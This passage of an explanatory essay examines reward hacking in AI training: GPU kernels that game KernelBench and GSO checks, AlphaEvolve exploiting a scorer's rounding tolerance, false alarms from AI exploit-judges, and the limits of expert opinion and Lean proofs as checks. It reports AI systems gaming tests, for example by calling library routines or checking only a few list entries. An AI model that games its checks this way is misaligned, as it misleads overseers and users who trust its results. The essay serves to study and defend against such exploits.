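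Testing other sizes would therefore have missed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues kept the size fixed and multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and the negative inputs exposed the exploit. Keeping the size fixed also avoids rejecting legitimate kernels, because programmers often make a kernel fast by writing it for one size of data.

Zhang and colleagues found a more widespread problem in the reference programs. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a fast mode for multiplying matrices, but KernelBench's reference programs left it off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by using it. With the fast mode on and the new correctness tests in place, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The faster references affected 23.6% of the tasks and the new tests affected 14%. Filtering rollouts would have been the wrong remedy for the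 slow references, because the fault was in the comparison and the kernels could be correct.

### When correct output still counts as an exploit

Some exploits give the right output on every input. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-5 with reinforcement learning and lists six types of exploit that appeared. In one, the program calls the PyTorch routine it was supposed to replace. In others, the program contains a new kernel but never runs it, ignores its result or uses it only to copy data. Testing on new inputs wouldn't expose these programs, so the trainer has to examine the code.

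The Stanford researchers likewise count calling PyTorch's built-in operations instead of writing a kernel as an exploit. By that rule, CUDA-L1's program with the 64-fold speedup is an exploit, because it is just a shorter PyTorch expression with no new kernel. Someone who wants a fast diagonal multiplication would call it a discovery, but someone training a model to write kernels might reasonably reject it. The designers have to decide which goal they intend, because no speed or correctness test can settle this.

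simonguozirui (2025), in *Static Kernel Code Checker*, added a program to KernelBench that searches code for suspicious patterns. It separates strictly prohibited patterns from merely possible exploits. A trainer could use this distinction to reject the prohibited programs and check the others.

### Two AI judges and 453 fast kernels

Zhang and colleagues provide an unusually clear record of false alarms. They asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to look for exploits in the code of 453 kernels that had passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six kernels, which the researchers then reviewed.

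| Task | Speedup | What the kernel did | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (hinge loss) | 8.3 | Matched the correct labels to rows instead of columns | Exploit |
| Running product | 4.3 | Stopped once the product reached zero | Exploit |
| Chain of image operations | 2.2 | Handled exactly 64 channels | Legitimate |
| Image-recognition network | 1.7 | Handled exactly 128 values | Legitimate |
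| Combining image features | 1.1 | Used a constant instead of calculating a length | Exploit |
| Network for sequences (LSTM) | 1.0 | Started from zeros instead of random numbers | Exploit |

The tenfold warning would have missed all four exploits. A different cutoff would not have separated them from the two legitimate kernels, because their speedups overlap.

The two legitimate kernels were designed for the exact sizes in their tasks, which is standard practice and contributed to the 2.2-fold speedup of the first. Both judges flagged these kernels because both had the same instructions to check whether a kernel would work for sizes other than those in the test. The two false alarms were therefore not independent, and the same judges would probably flag such kernels again. Penalising kernels flagged for this reason would train the model to avoid a useful optimisation.

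The verdict on the running product is also debatable. Once the product is exactly zero, every later product is zero too, unless the input contains infinity or an invalid number. Claude claimed that the kernel would fail on inputs whose product never reaches zero, but the kernel doesn't stop early on those inputs. If this kernel is legitimate, three of the six flags were false alarms.

Even on the original verdicts, a third of the flags were false, although the judges jointly flagged fewer than 0.5% of the legitimate kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged another 34 kernels, mostly for how they handled unusual inputs such as invalid numbers. Claude alone flagged another eight, which contained incorrect algebra whose effects were too small for the tests to detect. Requiring both judges to agree avoided most of the doubtful flags but let these eight faulty kernels through.

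Zhang and colleagues eliminated the four exploits by having the models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs or exact sizes. They did not do this for the whole benchmark, partly because each task would need a new description. Hiding the sizes everywhere would also make the kernels slower, because good kernels depend on them.

### A false alarm that contradicted its own review

METR runs a public challenge in which participants write a fast kernel and Claude reviews the code for exploits. In an undated blog post, *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, one participant describes adding a standard setting that can reduce waiting for memory. Claude judged the program legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking, but the system rejected it for reward hacking.

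The program probably wasn't rejected for its speed, because it processed about 423,000 numbers a second, slightly fewer than the participant's baseline of about 430,000. The mismatch between the review and the verdict suggests a fault in the software that turned one into the other. A trainer could look for such faults by storing each review and comparing it with the filter's action.

### Exploit rates and implausible numbers

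Published exploit rates vary with the tasks and with what each team counts as an exploit. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their system of AI agents. In GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software libraries, GPT-5 compared the models' solutions with those of human experts and, by majority vote, classified about 30% of attempts as exploits. Exploits that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts.

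One GSO task required a fast way to recognise a list of consecutive row numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a program that checked only the first, middle and last numbers. It would accept the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive and return the wrong row, but the tests contained no such list.

When GSO counts only solutions that reach at least 95% of the expert's speedup, the exploit rate falls to between 1% and 5%. The rate is a share of all attempts, and fewer attempts of any kind meet the stricter requirement, so the drop doesn't show that fast solutions are more trustworthy.

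An implausible number can still be a good reason to investigate. The start-up Wafer found a faulty kernel because "the number looked wrong", although the kernel had passed checks adopted from the CUDA-L1 team. The correct outputs were about 0.00006, but the test allowed errors of up to 0.001, so almost any set of small numbers would pass. Tests on an older version of the GPU's software did not reveal the fault, but the kernel crashed immediately on a newer version. Wafer then added a check that a kernel gives the same output each time it runs.

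## AI results that contradicted expert expectation

Wafer's engineers were right to distrust a number that looked wrong, because the kernel behind it was faulty, but experts can also distrust correct results. A training filter that removed every rollout whose method or conclusion a leading expert thought mistaken would have rejected several of the best-known results that AI systems have produced. In each case, a reliable check favoured the AI. Nobody has reported that a real training filter discarded any of these results. They are evidence about how reliable expert opinion is on problems where people could check it against something stronger.

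### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in a five-game Go match. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players usually prefer the third or fourth. It won that game, and the match four games to one.

AlphaGo included a network trained on records of past games to predict human moves. Cade Metz reported in *Wired* (2016) that this network estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37. A filter that discarded every move with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would have removed it.

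AlphaGo used the prediction more gently. As Silver, Huang and colleagues explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), the program searched possible continuations and gave each move a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the predicted probability and N is how often the search has already tried the move. A move with a probability of 50% has the larger bonus until the search has tried it 4,999 times. Its bonus is then equal to that of an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the positions after the improbable move look good, the search keeps returning to it. Human habit therefore affected how soon AlphaGo examined a move but could not veto it.

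The rules of Go made AlphaGo's win hard to fake. Players count the final position to decide the winner, the opponent can exploit any mistake, and AlphaGo could not alter the board or the count. The win is weaker evidence that the move was good, since a player can win despite a bad move.

Two games later, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78, which AlphaGo's network had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. This time the low probability was misleading, because AlphaGo's search had explored a strong move very little.

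### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Ten years later, AI systems contradicted experts on questions that could not be settled by playing a game. One concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some arrangement of the switches satisfies every rule.

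A set of n switches has 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the number. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying every setting, but these methods still took exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

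In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the new algorithm takes time

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n corresponds to c, and it shrinks as the puzzle grows. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, 0.5 for 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false.

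The decline is so slow that nobody could have confirmed the result by running the algorithm. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist, calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), a number with about 39,500 digits. A reward based on measured speed, such as the one for GPU kernels, would have given this discovery no credit.

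OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepted. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), also with a Lean proof. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens without human input. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a further simplification a month later.

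Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study the refutation of their hypothesis, together with Ryan Williams. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release. A monitor that kept only rollouts an expert could follow would probably have removed that first version, whatever the expert thought of the hypothesis.

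### Matrix multiplication and the exponent 9/4

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be less than 2, because the product has n² entries. Strassen's method lowered the best known power from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reached about 2.371. Many of them expected the exponent to be 2.

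OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. The result came in two parts, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In early October OpenAI published methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, at first only for complex numbers. In November it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. The new theorem implies that multiplying two 256-by-256 matrices takes at least 131,072 multiplications or divisions, twice the number of entries in the answer.

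The November proof starts by assuming that some algorithm beats 9/4. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress certain networks of small calculations that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and enough rounds of compression would shrink them below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

Outside mathematicians soon confirmed the October part using their own methods. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every number system in which division works. Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The main support for the November part is a Lean proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

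An expert who believed in an exponent of 2 would have had no reason to reject the October result, which looked like another step towards 2, but would have rejected the November one. Experts had expected the 3-SAT problem to be harder than it is and the matrix problem to be easier, so a trainer could not have corrected for their errors by always adjusting their estimates of difficulty in the same direction.

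### How wrong the experts were

Experts had been fairly careful about what they claimed to know. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow discussed several unproved assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH and the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain problems. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident in them, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI had disproved the stronger version of ETH and proved the Unique Games Conjecture. His forecast holds up quite well, but anyone who had used it in 2026 to filter out claimed disproofs would have discarded the refutation of ETH, which also refutes the stronger version.

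The belief that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 rested partly on taste. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described researchers' opinions about it as coming down to "a sense of how the world should be." Researchers can reasonably use that sense to choose what to work on, but it is a poor reason to discard a proof.

Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to take 10 to 20 years. OpenAI published one that October.

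Scepticism about any given problem was still usually correct. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have tried more than 3,720. An expert who predicted failure every time would have been right about more than 90% of the problems, but a filter that rejected results based on those predictions would have discarded all 372 solutions.

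A strong check lets a trainer stay sceptical of a surprising result and still recognise a real discovery. Suppose an expert puts the odds that a claimed refutation is right at 1 to 1,000, and the check passes every correct proof but only one wrong proof in a million. If the refutation passes, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour, even though the expert's initial doubt was reasonable. On a task such as writing a fair summary of a dispute, expert opinion may be the best check available, and the mathematical cases don't show how often that opinion would be wrong.

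### AlphaEvolve's loopholes

Checks on answers to mathematical problems can be weak too. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs and keep the versions that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested it on 67 problems, each with its own scoring program. AlphaEvolve matched or improved the best known answer to many of them, but it also found flaws in the scoring.

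Terence Tao describes on his blog how AlphaEvolve exploited a scorer's tolerance for rounding errors. The problem was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from at least four others. Because computers usually round decimals, the scorer accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the corners in almost the same spot, so distances that were only nearly equal passed the check.

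If the scorer treats distances as equal when they differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰, twelve corners can all pass by sitting in three clusters of four, each cluster less than 10⁻¹¹ wide. From any corner, the distances to the four corners of another cluster differ by less than 10⁻¹¹, so the scorer counts them as equal. The figure is effectively a triangle with each corner split into four nearly identical points.

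An expert who saw the picture would rightly have rejected it at once, but the lasting fix was to change the scorer. Tao recommends either exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value, with the score based on the worst case in that range.

The team took similar care with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. If a scorer checked the sofa's position only at separate moments, the sofa could pass through a wall between checks without being detected. The team's scorer counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With that scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa and found new shapes for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

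### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean guarantees only the exact formal statement and, as with the machine-translated theorems of He and colleagues, that statement may not mean what people intended. Gasarch expects people to find some bugs in Lean, but he thinks the main danger is that somebody translates a theorem into Lean incorrectly. For example, if "algorithm" were defined so that an algorithm could look up the answer in one step, Lean would accept a correct proof that 3-SAT is easy, but the result would be worthless and the proof would be an exploit.

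Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which is much less work than reading the proof. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement about 3-SAT with the intended one and found it correct. Its time limit was weaker than the paper's but still low enough to refute ETH. Maier read the statement for matrix multiplication, which is a short file compared with the 111-page paper. The statement allows addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, while the paper's main theorem also covers division. This gap is small because Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. However, the Lean proof does not establish the paper's minimum for each matrix size.

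The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the theorem but not the written argument.

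Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. A lemma in the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that readers should examine the written proof as carefully as any other.

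Using AI to compare the formal proof with the printed one brings back the problem of shared errors. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models wrote the Lean proof and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Models also compared it with the printed proof. Lean checks the formal proof without relying on these models, but the comparison still depends on them.

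When a model writes an ordinary argument and a formal proof in the same rollout, and the reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof, training also reinforces any faulty reasoning in the argument that the model silently corrected in the proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore recommends checking single steps of an argument, and warns that a strong prover may reach the conclusion by another route and skip the faulty step.

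Formal checking is still much better than none. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

Some theorems are hard to formalize in Lean. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow discusses a short classic proof by Clemens Lautemann about randomized algorithms. One step needs nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. If k is 3, this fails for lengths from 2 to 9, so the formal proof must treat short inputs separately, a detail that people ignore on paper. The hardest part was proving that a computer can combine a few strings of bits in a reasonable time, a step so obvious that Fortnow had left it out of his own account. He drafted the post to explain why some of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof, including a theorem that randomness adds no power to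 computers with very little memory. After he drafted it, OpenAI released a Lean proof of that theorem.
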